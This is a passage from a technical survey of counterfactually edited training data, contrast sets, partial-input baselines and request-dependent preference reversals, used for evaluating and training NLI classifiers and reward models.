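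For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs in two separate tasks. Workers rewrote only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in the other. Each task asked for two edits per pair, one toward each label that the original pair did not have.

Two of their examples show the difference:

| Part edited | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | "Students are indoors" becomes "Students are on the soccer field" | Entailment becomes contradiction |
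| Premise | A man standing on a river bank becomes a man standing there "with only a camera" | He is fishing. | Neutral becomes contradiction |

Three other workers then judged each edited pair. Kaushik and colleagues followed unanimous verdicts on whether to keep a pair and checked the other pairs themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its edits had passed, and discarded about 9% of the data.

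The two kinds of edits have very different effects on a hypothesis-only classifier, and a short calculation shows why. Let a be the share of original pairs that it labels correctly. When only the premise changes, the classifier gives the same label as before. If that label was right for the original, it is wrong for both premise edits. If it was wrong, it matches exactly one of the two. Its accuracy on the premise edits must therefore be

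(1 − a)/2.

For a = 69%, this gives 15.5%, close to the 15.4% that Kaushik and colleagues measured. However well the classifier has learned the clues, it labels exactly one example correctly in each set of three, made up of an original and its two premise edits. Such a set is the three-label version of a preference reversal.

The formula doesn't apply to hypothesis edits, because each one changes the classifier's input. The table shows the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier after training on each of two sets. Always guessing the most common label would score about 35%.

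| Tested on | Trained on all of SNLI | Trained only on the edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 69.0 | 32.4 |
| Pairs with an edited premise | 15.4 | 35.1 |
| Pairs with an edited hypothesis | 53.2 | 33.4 |

The old clues still gave the right label for more than half of the edited hypotheses. Workers turning an entailed sentence into a contradiction kept using the same devices, and "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Training only on the edited pairs removed the advantage these clues gave, probably because each original hypothesis appeared with the two labels it did not have before, which offset the clues in the newly written hypotheses.

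In preference data, the request corresponds to the premise and the response to the hypothesis. Editing the request so that a different response wins guarantees that a response-only scorer fails, as long as the new labels are right. Rewriting a response offers no such guarantee, because the rewriter may remove one clue and introduce another.

Edited text can also be recognisable. BERT, a language model widely used for classification at the time, distinguished original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On the NLI edits, its accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common answer, so short sentences seem to show fewer traces of the editor. Later evidence is mixed on whether training on such data makes classifiers more robust.

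### Contrast sets

Kaushik and colleagues wanted training data, whereas Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used similar edits only for testing and had experts make them. They recommend that the people who built a data set list the abilities it is supposed to test, then take examples from the test set and change each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The team did this for ten data sets, with an average of between one and five edited examples per contrast set.

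The part that stays fixed varies with the task, and sometimes within a single set. One original example pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that one of them shows two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, facing each other. Three edits change only the sentence, for example to say cats or three dogs, and another changes only one photograph. Every edit makes the sentence false.

An example about school uniforms comes closest to a preference reversal. The argument is that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate, which counts against the claim that uniforms should be worn. When the editor changes "worn" to "banned", the same argument counts in favour of the claim, so someone who reads only the argument can't tell which side it supports.

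Gardner and colleagues argued that crowd workers editing examples might not understand what the data set was meant to test, and that choosing examples because a particular model fails on them would tie the set to that model's quirks. They wrote that automatic editing usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". That objection is much weaker now for tasks like these, which current language models handle well. It still applies to preference data when one language model writes the new request and another confirms the label, as in RMGAP, because any weakness the two models share goes unnoticed.

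They scored models by consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. The figures are percentages for models that were at or near the best available in 2020.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
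| Is an argument for or against a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Consistency is a better measure than accuracy for reversals. A scorer that sees only the responses has the same average accuracy as a coin toss, but it never gets both comparisons in a reversal right, while a coin toss does a quarter of the time.

The most striking failure was in parsing, which means working out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". If that phrase becomes "with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of such sets, although it scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser had a fixed bias for each combination of words and almost never changed its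 decision based on the content of the phrase.

The edited examples might have been harder for people too, so the researchers tested team members who had not written the edits on four of the data sets. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. On the film reviews, people lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6. The test also checked the labels, though only for part of the collection and without anyone from outside the team.

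A model that fails a contrast set has a definite fault, but passing proves little, since nobody can write every possible edit.

### What a partial-input baseline can and cannot show

Low accuracy from a partial-input baseline, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, does not guarantee that the data set is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why, using two data sets built for the purpose.

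For one data set, researchers copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, because every hypothesis now appears equally often with all three labels. A model that receives both parts can score perfectly by reading the label in the premise. A premise-only model could do the same, which would expose the trick, so the other data set encodes the label in a pair of code words, one added to the premise and one to the hypothesis. For example, when the premise contains code word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. A model needs both parts to work out the label, but it doesn't need to understand the sentences.

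Real data contains milder versions of this. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples it had previously missed. In one of these, the premise ended in "camera" and the hypothesis described a boy crying. The word "camera" doesn't rule out crying, but similar premises in the training data describe children smiling at a camera, and those examples are labeled contradiction.

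The crude rule from the recursion example, which checks the request only for the word "teach", is a shortcut of the same kind, and a response-only baseline would not reveal it. Feng and colleagues' test would be easy to adapt to this case. A model given the two responses and a single word of the request should not do much better than chance unless that word is enough to determine which response is better.

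Feng and colleagues suspect that examples chosen to defeat a baseline model may be only just hard enough to do so. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about what happens next, uses wrong answers selected because a group of simple classifiers failed to identify them as wrong. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then answered the questions easily.

A hypothesis-only model's high score does not show that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Gururangan and colleagues came close to drawing that conclusion. They split SNLI's test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models "rely heavily" on clues in the hypothesis. But the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7%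 is far above chance.

To build the test set for *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) picked examples that a hypothesis-only model, or one that only counted words, had got right. They then kept the hypothesis and edited the context so that a different label applied. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original caption, in which she walked an ox in a green field. It follows from the edited caption, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. One of the two researchers wrote all 600 edits. The other labelled them without seeing the original or the intended label, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.78 and 0.76 on the two halves of the set, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

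A model trained on ordinary data, with its clues left in, got about three quarters of these examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was right only 42% of the time when the edit should have turned a neutral pair into an entailment. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16% on the SNLI half, so vocabulary alone does not explain the first model's success.

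Kaushik and colleagues' results are less reassuring. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. The two studies used different models, editors and ways of choosing examples, so their results don't show how large the problem was. Both scores are well above what a hypothesis-only model could get on such edits, which suggests that the models used the premise, though they could still have relied too much on the hypothesis.

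The same care is now needed with language models that act as judges. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses partial-input baselines to examine judges that read the record of an AI agent's work and identify what went wrong. The researchers also reverse the logic of a contrast set by moving one cue in the record and leaving the error where it is. The right answer stays the same, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. An equivalent test for a reward model would be to pad the losing response with harmless filler and check whether it starts to win.

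## Did training on edited examples make language classifiers more robust?

Contrast sets are only used to test a model, but counterfactually augmented data is also meant to improve one. To check whether it does, researchers usually trained a classifier on one kind of text, such as film reviews, and tested it on another, such as product reviews. A shortcut that works on film reviews, like treating "horror" as a bad sign, is less likely to work on reviews of kitchen appliances. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used classifiers such as BERT, which are tiny by current standards. Their scores are out of date, but the reasons edits helped or failed may still apply to reward models.

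### Gains on film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,707 original film reviews, on revised versions of the same reviews, and on both. After training on the originals, a simple classifier that weighs individual words got 80.0% of original test reviews right but 51.0% of revised ones, about the same as guessing. After training on revised reviews alone, it scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. Each half of the data contained clues that were misleading in the other half. After training on both, the classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews.

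Adding the revisions also doubles the size of the training set, so a fair comparison needs a classifier trained on twice as many originals. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two classifiers, each trained on about 3,400 reviews.

| Tested on | Word-weighing classifier, all originals | Word-weighing classifier, half revised | BERT, all originals | BERT, half revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
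| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The team tested five classifiers on the three outside sources, and training on the half-revised set gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With that training, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on ordinary film reviews, presumably because some shortcuts work there.

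For natural language inference, the benefit depended on which sentence people had edited. BERT got 66.3% of new premise edits right after training on about 3,300 pairs with edited premises, but 47.4% after training on as many pairs with edited hypotheses. That was hardly better than the 44.6% it got after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Hypotheses correspond to responses, so this result is a reason not to edit only responses.

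Training BERT only on premise edits was not enough either. It scored 50.6% on ordinary pairs, compared with 72.2% after training on just 1,670 ordinary pairs. When trained on the originals and both kinds of edit, it scored 64.6% on premise edits and 73.5% on ordinary pairs.

### Why the edits might help

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offered an explanation based on a linear model with two features. One feature, x₁, determines the label y. The other, x₂, has no effect on y, but both features depend on a common cause, z. In film reviews, x₁ could stand for the reviewer's opinion words and x₂ for the genre. A model fitted to exact values of x₁ gives x₂ no weight, but if x₁ is measured with some error, x₂ becomes useful because it carries indirect information about x₁.

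For example, let x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise and y = x₁ + noise, where z and each noise term are independent with variance 1. Let the measurement of x₁ add one more noise term of variance 1. The measured x₁ then has variance 3 and x₂ has variance 2. Their covariance is 1, and their covariances with y are 2 and 1. Least squares gives

weight on x₁ = (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (3 × 2 − 1²) = 0.6,

weight on x₂ = (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) / (3 × 2 − 1²) = 0.2.

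An editor who changes x₁ and the label but leaves x₂ alone breaks the link between x₂ and the label, so the weight on x₂ falls to zero. Text has no literal measurement error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the text imperfectly, which has a similar effect.

They tested this account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words are the ones that determine the label, replacing them should hurt performance on text from other sources more than replacing the rest. When they replaced every word the editors had changed, a classifier that weighs individual words lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp.

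The BERT results fit this explanation less well. BERT lost 31.4 points on Yelp when the edited words were gone, but also 13.6 when the unedited words were gone. The unedited words evidently contained something useful that was not specific to films.

### No advantage on inference at equal size

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested how well models trained on the inference edits handled outside text. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three sets: the 1,700 original pairs that people had edited, the same pairs with all their edits (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They drew the ordinary set five times so that one lucky sample wouldn't decide the result. They then tested the models on MultiNLI, which goes beyond photo captions.

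Training with the edits worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. One likely reason is repetition. An edited pair shares most of its words with the original, so the set with edits contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

RoBERTa did worse on one challenge test after training with the edits than after training on either of the other sets. The test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the hypothesis's logical relation to the premise. The editors often inserted "no", which probably strengthened the clue that the edits were supposed to remove.

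This result is weaker evidence against premise edits than the paper's title suggests. MultiNLI's pairs are unedited, and crowd workers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so some of the old clues still work on it. A classifier that uses the premise more carefully may therefore gain little there. Kaushik and colleagues had found a 20-point advantage, with training sets of equal size, on pairs with edited premises, where the old clues fail. But the training and test edits came from the same pool of editors, so part of that advantage may come from the classifier learning how they edit.

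### When every edit is of the same kind

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified a way correct edits can make a classifier worse. Suppose a training set contains two film reviews, and an editor replaces only the adjective in each.

| Review | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A charming romance. I stayed to the end. | Original | Positive |
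| A dull romance. I stayed to the end. | Edited | Negative |
| A dull horror film. I left early. | Original | Negative |
| A charming horror film. I left early. | Edited | Positive |

In the two originals, the adjective, the genre and the last sentence all predict the label. Once the edits are included, only the adjective does. "Romance" appears once with each label, and so does "I stayed to the end", so a linear model gives both zero weight. The edits have removed the genre shortcut, as intended, but they have also removed a real sign of what the viewer thought. A model trained only on the originals would classify a new review that reads "The plot made no sense and I left early" as negative, but a model trained on all four examples would have no basis for choosing a label.

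In the training data, a real clue that no editor changes looks just like a shortcut. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that if the edited clues carry a small enough part of the signal, training with the edits produces larger errors than training without them. In their example from natural language inference, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. The classifier learns to compare verbs and may then miss a contradiction between "two children" and "three children".

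To check this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by kind. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single kind and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on each kind of edit.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number changes | Negation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
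| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Classifiers trained on insertions scored about four points higher on new insertions but 14 points lower on negation changes. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, since results varied by several points between runs. Training on phrase replacements did the least harm, probably because the category is broad enough to include many other changes.

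On BoolQ's yes/no questions, however, training with word swaps raised accuracy on every kind of edit that Joshi and He tested, by nearly ten points for number changes. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn the other clues from the ordinary questions.

Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when the researchers included more kinds of edit in an SNLI training set fixed at 1,400 examples. With every kind included, the edited set beat ordinary data of the same size. Its advantage disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples, which suggests that further edits mostly repeated the same few changes.

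Training on edited instead of ordinary data barely changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI (60.2% against 59.7%), but it lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger classifier, from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa can learn more from ordinary examples, so it loses more when edits make useful clues look irrelevant. The negation problem also recurred, and accuracy on the test with the appended phrase fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

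Preference reversals carry the same risk if every rewritten request asks for a shorter or a longer answer, as in the experiment by Mao and colleagues.

### Looser edits and machine-made edits

If small, repetitive edits are the problem, freer rewriting might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite sentences from film reviews. They tuned one copy on positive text and another on negative. To reverse a sentence's sentiment, the copy tuned on the opposite sentiment wrote a new sentence that had to contain the original's main nouns, such as "movie" and "plot devices". In one version, it also kept the longest neutral opening of the original.

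Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 8,173 original sentences and, separately, on the same set with 2,203 sentences replaced by rewrites. With rewrites that kept the neutral opening, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.0% on expert-written contrast sets and from 90.4% to 91.9% on Amazon reviews. Two older programs that swapped or deleted individual words did less well. Human edits matched the rewrites on Amazon reviews and did better on the contrast sets, at 92.8%.

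Looser edits improved results only up to a point. Rewrites closer to the original sentence gave better results on contrast sets, tweets and Amazon reviews than other rewrites of the same sentence. Dropping the required nouns made results worse on nearly every test, because the output was then just a new sentence with the opposite sentiment.

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) used existing text to make the edits more varied. They trained a search system to find passages that resemble an example but have a different label, then gave GPT-3 words from those passages to use in its edit. Without these words, GPT-3 tended to rely on negation. When the premise said that someone's taxes were a hundred and thirty-five, its edited hypothesis was "My taxes are not $135." With the retrieved words, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135."

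Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 edits to MultiNLI's training set and tested on HANS, a challenge set in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it. Accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits and 72.6% with retrieval-based edits. Adding 1,700 retrieval-based edits to a training set of film reviews raised accuracy on tweets from 75.3% to 78.1%. The same number of human edits raised it to 75.8%, and the same number of ordinary Amazon reviews lowered it to 69.7%. On contrast sets, however, human edits gave the highest accuracy.

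Editing an image-caption pair means changing both the image and the caption. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) changed one noun in each caption and had an image generator draw both versions, keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. This produced 34,820 image-caption pairs. Training on them improved CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on several outside data sets.

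### Edits from newer language models

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used open language models from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its method, iFlip, prompts a language model to make a small edit that changes the label, then runs a BERT classifier on the result. If the classifier doesn't give the intended label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times.

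The table shows the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on the original examples with and without edits. The last column uses edits by Llama 3.3-70B and reports only the best result among six kinds of feedback, so it slightly overstates the method's performance.

| Edited part and test | No edits | Human edits | iFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, tested on ordinary film reviews | 77.9 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
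| Film reviews, tested on Amazon reviews | 75.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Film reviews, tested on human-edited reviews | 50.1 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Premises, tested on ordinary pairs | 40.9 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Premises, tested on human-edited premises | 33.4 | 50.9 | 33.9 |
| Hypotheses, tested on human-edited hypotheses | 33.9 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

Machine edits worked about as well as human ones on reviews but didn't help on premises, where human edits did. The classifier without edits had half as many training examples, so the first column overstates the benefit of editing. This doesn't affect the comparison between human and machine edits.

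The automatic check may explain part of the failure. In one published example, a girl pushes a scooter over grass among trees, and the hypothesis is that she is outside. BERT labelled this pair neutral, and the language model had to edit the premise to create a contradiction. It moved the girl indoors in three attempts. All three edits were correct, but BERT labelled two neutral and one an entailment, so the method rejected them. A checker that makes poor use of the premise can't reliably approve edits to it. The same risk arises if an existing reward model decides whether rewriting a request has changed which response wins. The strongest current language models would probably write and check such edits better, but these results don't measure that.

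### Conditions for a gain

The diversity of the edits is the most consistently supported explanation for when training on them helps. It accounts for the benefit of retrieval in CORE and for the failures that Joshi and He traced to single kinds of edit. Retrieval can also help people produce more varied edits. When Dixit and colleagues showed annotators the retrieved passages, the annotators departed further from the original wording than those who worked without the passages.

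It is less clear that edited examples need correct labels. Dixit and colleagues checked samples of their edits by hand and found that about 40% had the wrong label, yet training on the edits still helped. Howard and colleagues found that only about half of the rewrites they checked had reversed the sentiment as intended. In COCO-Counterfactuals, people matched 73% of the images to the intended caption, and training on the mismatched ones did no harm. These classifiers were also trained on thousands of correctly labelled originals, which may have limited the damage from wrong labels.

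Wrong labels would do more harm in preference reversals, where the two labels have to differ because the request changed. Suppose the original comparison is always labeled correctly but 40% of its rewritten partners are labeled wrong, and the model can't tell originals from rewrites. Then 80% of the labels are right overall, and a reward model that uses the request perfectly can get its total loss down to about 1.00 per reversal. A model that scores only the response can reach 1.39. Using the request therefore lowers the loss by only 0.39, less than a third of the reduction with clean labels.

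Whether edits are worth collecting also depends on what the same effort could otherwise produce. Edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data on reviews, but not on MultiNLI once there were more than a couple of thousand examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found in 2020 that edits for reading comprehension were worthwhile only if an edit cost much less than a new example. A later study by Bowman and others put the two costs about equal, which is why Huang and colleagues saw "no obvious value" in paying crowd workers for edits with the methods of the time.

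## Can a new request reverse the verdict on the same two responses?

Changing the question itself can reverse a preference, and so can adding information about who is asking, what the answer is for, or what a good answer should contain. It is unclear whether training on many reversals teaches a reward model to use requests in general, since two teams that tried it got opposite results.

Psychologists also use the term "preference reversal" for choices that change with how a question is asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains that people may choose A over B when asked directly and still rate B higher on a numerical scale. They also choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases mean the same thing. A reward model should not learn these effects, so a reversal meant for training must come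 from a user wanting something different. If the new request only rewords the old one and annotators still change their verdict, the model learns to copy a framing effect.

### Two essays about pineapple on pizza

Pitis and colleagues built a collection of reversals called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). In one example, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C and the origin of Hawaiian pizza in 1960s Canada, and the other covers sales, consumer choice and supply chains.

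RPR adds context to the question as either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion briefly states what matters, which in this example is either verified nutritional facts and historical data or the economic impact on the food industry. A scenario describes the person's situation. The first essay wins when the person is a high school student finishing a project for a nutrition class, and the second wins when the person is a student preparing for a national business studies competition.

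Both responses are single paragraphs announcing what "this essay" will explore, so they fail the original instruction to write a five-paragraph essay equally, and the label depends only on the added context. Word matching would also solve this example, because the first response contains "nutritional" and "historically" and the second contains "economic". The nutrition scenario mentions nutritional information and historical context, although the instructions for writing scenarios prohibited stating the criterion. The rules for Winograd schemas would have excluded a pair like this.

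When the student's purpose is missing, a reward model has to guess it, just as an annotator would. Pitis and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. Let Δ(c) be the true score gap between the responses in the real context c, and let D(c) be the model's estimate of that gap. If the model assumes some other context k, then

|Δ(c) − D(k)| ≤ |Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(k)|.

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context. The second is how much a wrong guess about the context changes its estimate. Suppose the true gap for the nutrition student is 2. The model would estimate 1.5 if it knew about the class, but it assumes a business competition and estimates −1.5. Of its total error of 3.5, 0.5 comes from poor judgment and 3 comes from the wrong guess, which stating the context would prevent.

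For the same reason, a context should not reveal too much. Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could simply identify the preferred response. Judging would then be trivial, and a reward model trained on such data would learn only to read the answer from the context.

### How GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reversals

Pitis and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and kept the 42,000 requests that had no single correct answer. For each request, they gave GPT-4 Turbo six categories from a list of 40, which included humour, cultural sensitivity and legal compliance. The model wrote two specific criteria from different categories, then a response to suit each one. Both responses had to be good enough that a reasonable person might prefer either.

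The instructions prohibited the model from using superficial criteria, such as "level of detail" and "simplicity", and from pairing direct opposites, such as concision and elaboration. Both rules make it harder for length alone to reverse the verdict.

GPT-4 Turbo then checked every proposal against five requirements. Pitis and colleagues instructed it to expect most proposals to fail and to reject any that did not clearly meet all five. About 32,000 pairs remained. For each criterion, the model wrote a scenario of up to 100 words, criticised and revised its draft, then checked the result in a separate step. If either half of a pair failed, the researchers discarded both. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, about 27% of the number of initial requests. No request appears in both sets.

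To check the labels, the researchers judged 100 comparisons with criteria and 100 with scenarios, with the responses in random order and without being shown which was meant to win. They agreed with the labels on 97% of the criteria comparisons and 95% of the scenario comparisons. With only 100 comparisons, the true rate for scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The researchers had also designed the data set and knew what kind of difference to look for, so outside annotators might agree less often. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for agreement made the winner rather easy to identify once the context is known.

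### Gains on the same kind of data

The fine-tuning started from Mistral RM, a seven-billion-parameter reward model already trained on ordinary preference data. The fine-tuning set contained 10,167 comparisons with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios, and 13,333 from UltraFeedback with a generic context, such as "Overall quality". The table shows accuracy on the RPR test set, in percent.

| Model | Question only | With criterion | With scenario |
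|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2, 7B | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0–50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

With only the question, every model scored close to 50%. Scoring both halves of each reversal would give exactly 50%, so the small differences suggest that the test used only one half of each pair. There is therefore no direct count of how often a model got both halves right, but the accuracies set a minimum. If 1.5% of judgments are wrong, at most 3% of pairs can contain an error, so the fine-tuned model got both halves right in at least 97% of pairs when given criteria. For the original Mistral RM with scenarios, the minimum is only about half of pairs.

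Mistral RM already did well with criteria before any training on RPR data. Ordinary preference training had evidently taught it to use a plain statement of what the user wants. It did worse with scenarios, which require inferring what a person in that situation would need, and fine-tuning helped most there.

After fine-tuning, the model agreed with the labels slightly more often than the researchers did. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning how GPT-4 Turbo writes a response to fit a criterion. GPT-4 Turbo itself probably scored low on scenarios because it had to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, without explaining its reasoning, and ties counted as random choices.

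The fine-tuning data did not include both halves of every reversal. Pitis and colleagues randomly selected one of the two criterion comparisons from each pair, and one of the two scenario comparisons. If the draws were independent, each response won once in about half of the pairs, and the same response won both times in the other half. A response-only scorer could memorise the winners in that second half, but this would not help it with new pairs, because the winners were determined by chance and no feature of the responses could predict the label across the whole set. The model went through the data only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual pairs.

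A simpler way to collect request-dependent comparisons, then, would be to take two good responses, toss a coin to decide which should win, and write one request that favours it. With only one request, a pair wouldn't show that its verdict can reverse, and it couldn't test whether a model picks the right winner under opposing requests. But a scorer that sees only the responses would still be at chance on new comparisons, as long as the writer can find a convincing request for whichever response the coin selects.

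### Gains on other data

The next table shows how the same fine-tuning changed accuracy, again in percent, on tests that Pitis and colleagues did not build from RPR.

| Test | Added context | Mistral RM | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted Bench | None | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Multifaceted Bench | System prompt | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| RewardBench | None | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| RewardBench | What each part tests | 83.3 | 87.1 |
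| Chatbot Arena | None | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Guessed by GPT-4 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | Written by GPT-4, which knew the winner | 85.9 | 90.9 |

Multifaceted Bench gives the best evidence of transfer. It comes from another team's collection of system prompts, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave. Pitis and colleagues paired responses written to the same question under different system prompts, for a total of 918 comparisons. Without the system prompt, the reward model was near chance both before and after fine-tuning. With it, fine-tuning added almost 11 points. The fine-tuned model beat Llama 3 Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters and scored 68.7%. The labels may be less reliable than RPR's, since the other team did not design the data for such comparisons.

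On tests where ordinary quality often decides the winner, the gains were small or absent. RewardBench accuracy without added context rose by two points. The researchers did not report a version trained for equally long on ordinary comparisons alone, so the reversals may not have caused this gain. On 1,000 choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, an online chatbot comparison site, accuracy without context fell by 0.4 points, or four comparisons.

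GPT-4 wrote the context for the last row after seeing which response the person had preferred, so it could describe the winner's strengths. The 90.9% in that row therefore shows only that the reward model can recognise which response fits a description. When GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing the request and the responses but not the choice, fine-tuning lowered accuracy slightly.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers separately fine-tuned Mistral RM on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection, each with a written criterion. The better response in that collection is usually evident without the criterion. On its test set, Mistral RM scored 89.4% without the criteria and 91.5% with them. Training on this larger set lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%, while training with RPR raised it to 78.7%. On RewardBench with added context, the two training sets gave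 nearly the same result, 87.0% and 87.1%.

Prometheus-2 fits the same pattern. Its developers trained it on 300,000 examples specifically to judge responses against written criteria, yet it did worse on RPR than Mistral RM did before fine-tuning. The models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled run. Together, the results suggest that adding criteria to ordinary comparisons does little if a model can usually find the winner without the criteria.

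Fine-tuning also helped a smaller reward model, built on Gemma with two billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 90.9% on RPR scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench.

### Criteria that ask for nonsense or bad answers

Pitis and colleagues tested whether models would follow a criterion that conflicts with their usual preference. They added two unusual criteria to comparisons from Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench, the Preference Collection's test set. The nonsense criterion calls for a response that makes no sense and a random rating, so a model that follows it should agree with the original labels half the time. The negative criterion calls for examples of how an assistant should not respond, with poor responses rated higher, so agreement should be as low as possible.

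The table shows agreement with the original labels, in percent.

| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 | 68.5 | 87.6 | 61.8 | 71.1 |
| Mistral RM | 66.7 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 50.5 |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 53.5 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 45.2 | 28.9 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
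| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8 | 49.3 | 39.3 | 30.9 |

The negative criterion is the more useful test because it has a clear right answer. If a model normally agrees with the labels at rate a, reversing all its preferences would lower agreement to 1 − a. For the fine-tuned model, full reversal would mean about 23% agreement on Chatbot Arena and 9% on Preference Bench, but its agreement fell only to 51.8% and 29.3%. On Chatbot Arena, it chose the better response about half the time instead of favouring the worse one.

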